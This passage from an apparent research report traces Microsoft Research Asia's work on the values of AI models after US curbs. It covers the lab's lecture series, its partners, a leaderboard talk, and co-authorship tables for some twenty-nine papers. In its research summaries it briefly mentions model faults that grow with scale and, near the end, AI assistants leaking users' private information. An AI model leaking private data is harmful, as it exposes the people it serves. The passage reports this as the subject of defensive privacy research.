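The lecture series shifted towards American universities during the years of the curbs. In the first eight lectures, from November 2022 to November 2023, only one speaker, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM, worked in the United States. Five of the next eight speakers did: Diyi Yang of Stanford, Evans and Bernard Koch of Chicago, Yu Xie of Princeton (who also directs a research centre at Peking University), and Sherry Wu of Carnegie Mellon. The other three worked at Renmin University, City University of Hong Kong, and the Polytechnic University of Valencia in Spain.

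Some of the lectures were directly relevant to the group's methods. Evans spoke about using language models as stand-ins for human subjects and described nine flaws that make them unrealistic, including a bias towards socially acceptable answers and a tendency to give answers that are too alike. The first flaw is also a problem when measuring a model's values by questioning it, and is much like the weakness that led Duan and colleagues to reject moral questionnaires. In June 2025, two months after the group presented its own leaderboard, Koch argued that AI researchers' habit of judging progress by benchmark scores had rewarded accuracy at the expense of other goals, such as making models easier to interpret.

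No lecture in the series took place between November 2023 and July 2024, when the *Times* reported the debate over the lab and Microsoft made its relocation offers. The series had been irregular before, so this may be a coincidence. The record also lists no lectures after 4 July 2025, although Microsoft edited it eleven months later. Staff may be slow to add lectures, since they seem to have uploaded the speakers' portraits for May to July 2025 only around the end of that year. But eleven months is a long delay, and the series may have stopped.

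### Partners and open calls

The Societal AI record also lists 16 outside investigators with projects in the programme. Six are at universities in mainland China, four in South Korea, two in Hong Kong, and one each in Japan, Britain, Spain and Australia. None is in the United States, so American scholars have taken part mainly as speakers. The lab's job is to work with the Asia-Pacific region, so the absence of American investigators need not reflect political caution.

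Two of these investigators also co-wrote values papers with the group. JinYeong Bak of Sungkyunkwan University, whose project was about generating arguments that fit human values, co-wrote the superalignment survey. Linus Huang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose project was on value alignment that adapts to users, co-wrote *Beyond Human Norms*. The 2022 chip rule widened restrictions on 28 Chinese bodies, including four universities. None of the 16 investigators works at those four, which is consistent with Microsoft's ban on military-linked universities.

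Huang was one of three scholars on the Societal AI theme in the 2024 round of StarTrack, the lab's programme for visiting academics. The other two, from Renmin and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, worked on simulating societies with language models and on evaluating those models. StarTrack continued in 2025. Microsoft Research's *2025 MSRA StarTrack Seminar* (2025) lists a July meeting in a room at the Beijing office, and the next call for applicants closed on 15 December. In April 2026 the company set up a page for another academic scheme, Microsoft Research's *MSRA Honorary Scholars* (2026).

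These schemes serve the whole lab, so they are better evidence that Beijing stayed open to academics than that work on values did well. The calls closest to the group's subjects are older. Xie's profile mentions two fellowship challenges, one on aligning language models, run with the British responsible-AI programme BRAID, and one on copyright. Both had closed by April 2026, and the profile mentions no newer call on either subject.

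### Yi's leaderboard talk

The clearest view of the group's scientific work after the curbs comes from a talk at an alignment workshop, which FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, published on 22 April 2025. In *Value Compass Leaderboard*, Yi (2025) argued that training models to follow instructions and please users isn't enough, because some faults get worse as models grow and larger models can bring unforeseen risks. Yi proposed studying a model's values, treating them as a hidden variable that guides its behaviour. Researchers who could measure that variable might predict bad behaviour before it happened.

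As evidence, Yi said that the group had found a "clear correlation" between models' reported risks and their priorities among human values, and that it could reduce the risks by telling a model which values it held, such as safety or benevolence. Neither finding is conclusive. A company that trains its model heavily for safety will probably change both its measured values and its misbehaviour, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A model that behaves better after being told to value safety may only be following an instruction, which is the kind of alignment that Yi considered insufficient.

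The leaderboard scored 30 models. As in *Raising the Bar*, a program writes new questions to suit each model, so different models may face different questions. A ranking therefore depends on whether the program can make those questions equally revealing, a problem the short talk did not cover.

To illustrate the scores, Yi compared OpenAI's o3-mini with R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models differed most clearly on stimulation and self-direction, two values from Schwartz's list. Asked whether traditional or experiential learning matters more, o3-mini chose experiential learning because it builds skills such as creativity, while R1 chose traditional learning because students still have to pass traditional exams. Similarly, a model that ranks self-direction high might be quicker to tell the woman with the ageing father that she is free to build her own career. One pair of answers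 can't establish a cultural difference, though, and R1's answer could reflect practical concerns about exams more than its values.

The comparison also gives some evidence of how freely Beijing staff could use OpenAI's models, a question that the limits reported in January 2024 left open. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, less than three months before FAR.AI published the talk. Someone on the team could therefore test a recent OpenAI model soon after its release, though colleagues or partners outside China might have run it.

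### Work that never began

Microsoft allowed its Beijing staff to compare American and Chinese models in public, endorse a research agenda on values and invite American professors to lecture. It seems to have considered the work useful, or at least harmless. The research is attractive because it needs few restricted chips, is published openly and gives the company something to show politicians who suspect the lab of helping Beijing. In August 2026, Microsoft Research's description of the Social Computing Group still put value alignment first.

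Web pages seldom record a project that a manager or lawyer stopped before it started. Yi's example was about how children should learn. Comparing o3-mini's and R1's answers about Taiwan or press freedom would have tested the models' values more sharply, but it would have been much riskier for an American company in Beijing. The group may have avoided such questions because Microsoft told it to, because its researchers preferred to, or because education was easier to explain in a short talk.

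Hiring is just as hard to see from outside. If the company did stop hiring in China in 2024, as one source told the *South China Morning Post*, the group may have turned away good candidates for two years without any change to the names on its page. A count of departures would miss this, though failing to hire two researchers would set the programme back about as much as losing two. Lian's notice shows that the group could still take interns in 2026, but not that it could hire permanent staff.

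## Who wrote the values papers together, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025, when Jindong Wang started at William & Mary, and October 2026, the lab's staff posted at least sixteen papers on the values of AI models. Xing Xie and Xiaoyuan Yi co-wrote all of them. Jindong Wang co-wrote two, the later one posted in April 2025. The group also found many new partners, and most of those with a known employer work in Asia.

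### Which papers count

This section uses the date and authors of each paper's first version, as for 2023 and 2024. This affects the *Value Compass Leaderboard*, which had 11 authors in January 2025 and 14 by a conference that summer.

Most of the sixteen papers are on Yi's publication list, which runs to April 2026. Starting from that list could exaggerate Yi's role, but dblp's bibliography of Xie's work (*Xing Xie 0001*) shows no values paper without Yi in the first eight months of 2025. Coverage is thinner after that. Only one preprint is known from the second half of 2026, but there are probably others.

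The rule leaves out several papers by the same people on neighbouring subjects, such as personality tests for models, the honesty of models that read images, and knowledge of Asian cultures. It also leaves out *The Incomplete Bridge* (July 2025), on how AI researchers use and misuse psychology. The hardest paper to classify is *CultureVLM* (January 2025), by Jindong Wang, Xie and others. It covers how well models that read images understand the cultures of over 100 countries, which is closer to knowledge than to values. Counting it would put Jindong Wang on three of 17 papers instead of two of 16.

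The DOVE benchmark, from *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (2026), is probably also the group's work. Its code is in an account under the name of Jaehyeok Lee, who wrote a 2025 paper with Yi. The counts exclude the DOVE paper because its author list is unconfirmed.

The earlier count missed at least one paper. *LLM-GLOBE*, posted in November 2024, compared the cultural values of Chinese and American models, and its coauthor Jindong Wang gave the Beijing lab as his address. Adding it would put him on four of 14 papers in the first period instead of three of 13. The comparison below keeps the original 13, so it slightly understates how far his share fell.

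### What the papers were about

Jindong Wang had studied culture at the lab, and it became one of the core group's main subjects after he left. In *CAReDiO* (April 2025), Wang, Jing Yao, Yi, Xie and Zhicheng Dou of Renmin University selected training data for a culture by how well it represents that culture and how much it differs from others. In Korea, for example, advice to respect one's parents might pass the first test but fail the second, since people almost everywhere would agree with it.

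Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used Singaporeans' answers to the World Values Survey to test whether a model told to play a member of a subgroup would choose that subgroup's most common answer. GPT-4.1 did so 57.4 per cent of the time. Further training on the survey data improved accuracy on subgroups the models had not seen by 17.4 per cent on average. But the models were already better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans, and by some measures the training widened the gap.

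DOVE examines what models write at length instead of having them rate statements. Its summary on a conference site opens with the question "Should I prioritize my family or my personal goals?", the problem faced by the woman with the ageing father.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Re3Culture, a dataset built with over 700 participants, more than 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filtered a pool of questions, keeping those whose answers depend on values. Participants then rated the questions and answered only those they scored at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They stated both how they would respond and which values they would put first.

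Scores on an abstract questionnaire only weakly predicted what people put first in a concrete case. Two Singaporeans who both rate family highly might still give a woman opposite advice about a job. Models playing members of a culture also produced a narrower range of values than the real members did. The differences between cultures are less certain, because participants kept only the questions they expected to divide their culture from others.

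Yao and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including *CAReDiO*, for using models to imitate members of a culture. Three of the five people who wrote that paper, besides Dou, were therefore revising a method they had used with Jindong Wang eighteen months earlier.

A second group of papers is about aligning a model with several values at once. *PICACO* (2025) does this through the instructions a model reads, without retraining it. A 2025 NeurIPS conference paper by Hanze Guo, Yao and others uses counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if something were different) to steer a model between sets of values. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) starts from a fault in a popular method that trains one expert model per value and merges them. Because values overlap, strengthening one expert can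 affect the other values, so a model adjusted to favor tradition may also become more obedient.

The papers on measurement include the *Value Compass Leaderboard*, the subject of Yi's workshop talk, and *AdAEM* (May 2025), which automated the search for questions that bring out differences between models. *Towards Better Value Principles* (2025) compared the lists of principles that developers use for alignment. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (June 2025) examined the harm that aligning models with particular values can cause, and *The Morality of Probability* (September 2025) looked for implicit moral biases. In *IROTE* (2025), which fits the rule loosely, Bai, Duan and colleagues tried to bring out stable human-like traits, including values, by having a model reflect on itself.

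Other papers put models with given values into groups. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities* (December 2025) varied the mix of values in a community of AI agents. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a simulated world in which agents talk, explore and compete for resources, and changed how common each value was. A few values strongly affected how the whole community behaved, including some that the models did not favour by default. Human communities may respond differently from these simulated ones.

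Two papers are about training. Microsoft lists *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (March 2026), which Yaodong Yang co-wrote. It takes a kind of training that developers use for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and adapts it to moral reasoning. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (March 2025) argues for improving an AI's competence and its conformity to human values at the same time.

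### The authors

Xie and Yi are on every paper, so the table leaves them out.

| First posted | Paper | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *Value Compass Leaderboard* | Jing Yao, Jindong Wang, Muhua Huang and Zhicheng Dou, with Shitong Duan, Peng Zhang and Tun Lu of Fudan, and Yuzhuo Bai and Maosong Sun of Tsinghua |
| March 2025 | *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* | HyunJin Kim, Jing Yao, Muhua Huang, JinYeong Bak, James Evans |
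| April 2025 | *CAReDiO* | Jing Yao, Jindong Wang, Zhicheng Dou |
| May 2025 | *AdAEM* | Shitong Duan, Peng Zhang, Dongkuan Xu, Jing Yao, Tun Lu, Ning Gu |
| June 2025 | *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* | Sooyung Choi, Jaehyeok Lee, Jing Yao, JinYeong Bak |
| By July 2025 | *Towards Better Value Principles* | Bingbing Xu, Jing Yao, Aishan Maoliniyazi, Xiaofeng Meng |
| July 2025 | *PICACO* | Han Jiang, Dongyao Zhu, Zhihua Wei, Ziang Xiao |
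| August 2025 | *IROTE* | Yuzhuo Bai, Shitong Duan, Muhua Huang, Jing Yao, Zhenghao Liu, Peng Zhang, Tun Lu, Maosong Sun |
| September 2025 | *The Morality of Probability* | Eoin O'Doherty, Nicole Weinrauch, Andrew Talone, Uri Klempner, Yi Zeng |
| October 2025 | *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment* | Hanze Guo, Jing Yao, Xiao Zhou |
| December 2025 | *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities* | Muhua Huang, Qinlin Zhao |
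| March 2026 | *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* | Zhaowei Zhang, Xiaohan Liu, Xue-Peng Zhu, Junchao Huang, Ceyao Zhang, Zhiyuan Feng, Yaodong Yang |
| April 2026 | *Human Values Matter* | Xiangxu Zhang, Jiamin Wang, Qinlin Zhao, Hanze Guo, Linzhuo Li, Jing Yao, Xiao Zhou |
| April 2026 | *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* | Bryan Chen Zhengyu Tan, Zhengyuan Liu, Jing Yao, Nancy Chen, Roy Ka-Wei Lee |
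| 2026 | *Disentangling Consensus* | JianKui Zhou, Jing Yao, Peng Zhang, Ning Gu, Zhan Hu, Tun Lu |
| October 2026 | *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* | Jing Yao, Hyunjin Hwang, Weihua Zheng, Bryan Chen Zhengyu Tan, Jia Wang Peh, Dylan Raharja, JinYeong Bak, Roy Ka-Wei Lee, Rui Cao, Yuki Arase, Jacki O'Neill, Zhicheng Dou, Furu Wei |

Xie, Yi and Yao all give Microsoft Research Asia as their affiliation on the October 2026 paper, the latest evidence that they still work there. Furu Wei and Jacki O'Neill, who had not appeared on the group's earlier values papers, give the same affiliation, so at least two more people at the lab had worked on the subject.

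### The two periods side by side

| Measure | August 2023 to December 2024 | January 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 13 | 16 |
| Different authors | 36 | 58 |
| Median authors per paper | 5 | 7 |
| Authors on one paper only | 26 (72%) | 40 (69%) |
| Ties | 147 | 336 |
| Papers with Xing Xie | 13 (100%) | 16 (100%) |
| Papers with Xiaoyuan Yi | 11 (85%) | 16 (100%) |
| Papers with Jing Yao | 6 (46%) | 12 (75%) |
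| Papers with Jindong Wang | 3 (23%) | 2 (13%) |
| Papers with Xiting Wang | 3 (23%) | 0 |
| Papers with Shitong Duan | 3 (23%) | 3 (19%) |
| Papers with Muhua Huang | 1 (8%) | 4 (25%) |
| Papers with Jianxun Lian | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Papers with Fangzhao Wu | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted tie, Xie and Yi | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Weighted tie, Xie and Yao | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| Weighted tie, Xie and Jindong Wang | 0.70 | 0.35 |

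The group posted about three papers every four months in both periods, with 13 in 17 months and then at least 16 in 22. The number of ties more than doubled to 336, but 105 of them come from the October 2026 paper, which has 15 authors. That paper accounts for 31 per cent of the ties by count but 12 per cent by weight. Longer author lists also explain why the weighted tie between Xie and Yi stayed level although they wrote five more papers together.

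The biggest change at the centre is that Yao went from co-writing just under half of the papers to three-quarters. If Xie and Yi both dropped out of the second network, 40 of the 56 remaining authors would still form a single group centred on Yao, and the other 16 would split into three separate outside teams. In the first period, six authors depended on Jindong Wang for any link to the network that did not run through Xie, but no one depends on Wang in this way in the second.

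These figures are based on few papers. One paper more or fewer would change a person's share in the second period by about six percentage points, so the fall in Duan's share from 23 to 19 per cent is not meaningful. The papers are also not independent, since a student who starts a project with Yi tends to write the sequel with Yi.

Author lists are a crude record of who works with whom. Someone who advised on a project every week and someone who supplied a dataset once are each listed once, and colleagues who talk daily but publish separately don't appear together. Lian and Wu worked in the same group as Yi throughout, but between them they appear on only one of these 29 papers.

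### What became of Jindong Wang's ties

Jindong Wang posted *CAReDiO* with Yao, Yi and Xie three months into his new job. Three months is a short time to design a method, build the data, train models and write up the results, so they probably began it while he was still in Beijing. The paper therefore doesn't prove that he kept working with the lab after he moved. The same is more obviously true of the *Value Compass Leaderboard*, which appeared in the month he started.

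He wrote one values paper with Yao and Yi in 2023 and 2024, then appeared on these two with them within four months of leaving. His work overlapped with theirs on culture, at least for *CAReDiO*, and his ties to the core group may have been getting stronger when he left.

Jindong Wang wrote more with Xie. dblp lists five preprints by the two between January and August 2025: the two values papers, a large study of general scales for evaluating AI, a test of whether models answer questions about facts that change over time, and *CultureVLM*. They wrote the test with Soyeon Kim and Steven Whang. The four had already worked together on a 2024 benchmark, so the test probably continued an existing partnership. Still, it shows that he and Xie had joint work to post seven months after his move.

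Moving the boundary from January to July 2025 makes the test fairer because it allows for the delay between doing research and posting it. Papers that he and the group started in 2024 then mostly fall in the first period. The months come from CSAuthors and dblp. *Towards Better Value Principles* has no known preprint, so its date is that of its conference in July.

| Measure | August 2023 to June 2025 | July 2025 to October 2026 |
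|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18 | 11 |
| Different authors | 41 | 52 |
| Papers with Xing Xie | 18 (100%) | 11 (100%) |
| Papers with Xiaoyuan Yi | 16 (89%) | 11 (100%) |
| Papers with Jing Yao | 11 (61%) | 7 (64%) |
| Papers with Jindong Wang | 5 (28%) | 0 |
| Papers with Shitong Duan | 5 (28%) | 1 (9%) |
| Papers with Xiting Wang | 3 (17%) | 0 |

The break is much clearer with the later boundary, where Jindong Wang goes from five of 18 papers to none of 11. If he had kept joining papers at the old rate, and each paper were an independent draw, he would have had about a 3 per cent chance, (13/18)¹¹, of missing all eleven. But that rate includes the two culture papers he wrote without Yi or Yao. In 2023 and 2024 he was on only one of Yi's eleven values papers, and at that rate he would miss eleven in a row about 35 per cent of the time. His collaboration with Xie on values seems to have ended,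 but he worked with Yi and Yao too irregularly for a gap of this length to be strong evidence that they have stopped.

With the later boundary, Yao's share is also almost flat, at 61 and 64 per cent. Her rise therefore began in the first half of 2025, when she was on all five of the group's values papers, and was not caused by Jindong Wang's absence.

None of the six co-authors he had brought in returned to the values papers after he left. Cheng Li and Qingsong Wen co-wrote *CultureVLM* in January 2025, and neither has a known later paper with the group. Sunayana Sitaram wrote with Xie again, in a March 2025 study of how unequally models learn new knowledge in different languages, but their connection was now through Fangzhao Wu.

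Qinlin Zhao, one of Jindong Wang's collaborators, stayed at the lab. Zhao was first author on a 2024 paper with Wang and Xie about competition between AI agents, then worked with Yi on both papers about values in agent communities, and listed Microsoft Research Asia as an affiliation in 2026. Wang's interest in groups of agents thus seems to have continued at the lab after he left, as his interest in culture did.

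### Ties that ended and ties that lasted

Of the 36 people who wrote values papers in the first period, 15 also wrote them in the second. At least ten of the other 21 still published with Xie or Yi on something else.

The best example is Xiting Wang, whose count of values papers in the table falls from three to none after the move to Renmin. Yet the ACL Anthology lists a 2026 paper that Wang wrote with Yao, Yi, Xie and Yifan Gong, all of whom had worked together on *Value FULCRA* in 2023. The 2026 paper presents a way to pick the most useful examples when training a model on human feedback. The table excludes it because it is about a training method rather than any particular value.

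Xiting Wang also continued to work on values separately from the lab. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds where a model encodes a value in its internal activity and adjusts that activity directly. The method did 29.6 per cent better on average than competing methods across Schwartz's ten values. Wang co-wrote the paper without anyone on the lab's staff, so Wang's move created a second place in Beijing where people study model values.

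The collaboration with Fudan was the steadiest. Fudan researchers were on three of the first 13 papers and at least four of the next 16, most recently in 2026. Among them, Peng Zhang was on two of the first 13 and Tun Lu on one, and both were on four of the next 16. Maosong Sun of Tsinghua was on two papers in each period. JinYeong Bak of Sungkyunkwan University was on one of the first 13 and three of the next 16.

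Most of the growth came from Asia. Xiting Wang was the only Renmin author in the first period. In the second, Renmin scholars were on at least five papers, through Dou and through Xiao Zhou's students and colleagues at its school of AI. Renmin is in Beijing, so working with it needs no visa and moves no data across a border, which would have suited a group whose employer was worried about both. It is also close, and Yao studied there. Singapore is the other addition, with five authors from the Singapore University of Technology and Design on the October 2026 paper. The lab opened a Singapore site in July 2025, but no author of that paper lists it as an address.

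Neither *IROTE* nor the October 2026 paper lists an affiliation with any of the four universities on the Entity List. These universities were also absent in the first period, so Microsoft's ban on military-linked universities had no visible effect on the group's author lists in either period.

### Where the Western ties came from

At least eight of the sixteen papers have a co-author at a Western university, about the same proportion as in 2024, when at least four of eight did. If researchers who had left the lab were bringing in Western partners, that proportion should have risen, and the papers should include co-authors other than Jindong Wang from his new university, William & Mary. No such co-author is known, although the affiliations of many newcomers are not known.

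Muhua Huang co-wrote four of the eight papers. Huang was at the University of Chicago when the superalignment survey appeared in December 2024 and at Stanford by August 2025. James Evans, also of Chicago, joined the next superalignment paper in March 2025, six months after lecturing for the lab's Societal AI programme. The lecture invitation probably contributed more to this collaboration than any departure did. Dongkuan Xu of North Carolina State had been writing with Yi and Xie since early 2024.

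Ziang Xiao, who also works in the United States, joined through a different connection. Xiao has written four papers with Yi: the later version of *Raising the Bar*, *PICACO*, *The Incomplete Bridge* and a 2026 paper on simulating personalities. Han Jiang, the former intern from Tongji, is a co-author of all four and most likely connected the two. If so, someone who had left the lab did bring in a Western partner, but Jiang was a student whose internship was always going to end.

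Roy Ka-Wei Lee lists the University of British Columbia as an affiliation on the October 2026 paper. The university is in Vancouver, where Microsoft had planned to move some of its Beijing researchers, and this coincidence could wrongly suggest that Lee's link to the group came from that plan. Lee's earlier paper with the group, the study of Singapore, had some of the same co-authors, which suggests the tie began there.

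Only the link to Diyi Yang of Stanford could plausibly have come through Jindong Wang. Yang wrote *DyVal*, a 2024 test that generates its own questions, with Wang, Xie and others. In March 2026 she was the last author of *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written with Lian, Yi and Xie. *Contextualized Privacy Defense* gives an AI assistant a second model that advises it, step by step, on what it may share. After training on cases where the assistant had leaked private information, the system protected 94.2 per cent of the sensitive items in new situations. The paper is about privacy, so it doesn't count as a values paper here.

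Jindong Wang is not on that paper. Xie had also co-authored *DyVal*, and Yang had also lectured in the Societal AI series. Xie could have arranged the collaboration from Beijing without help from anyone who had left.
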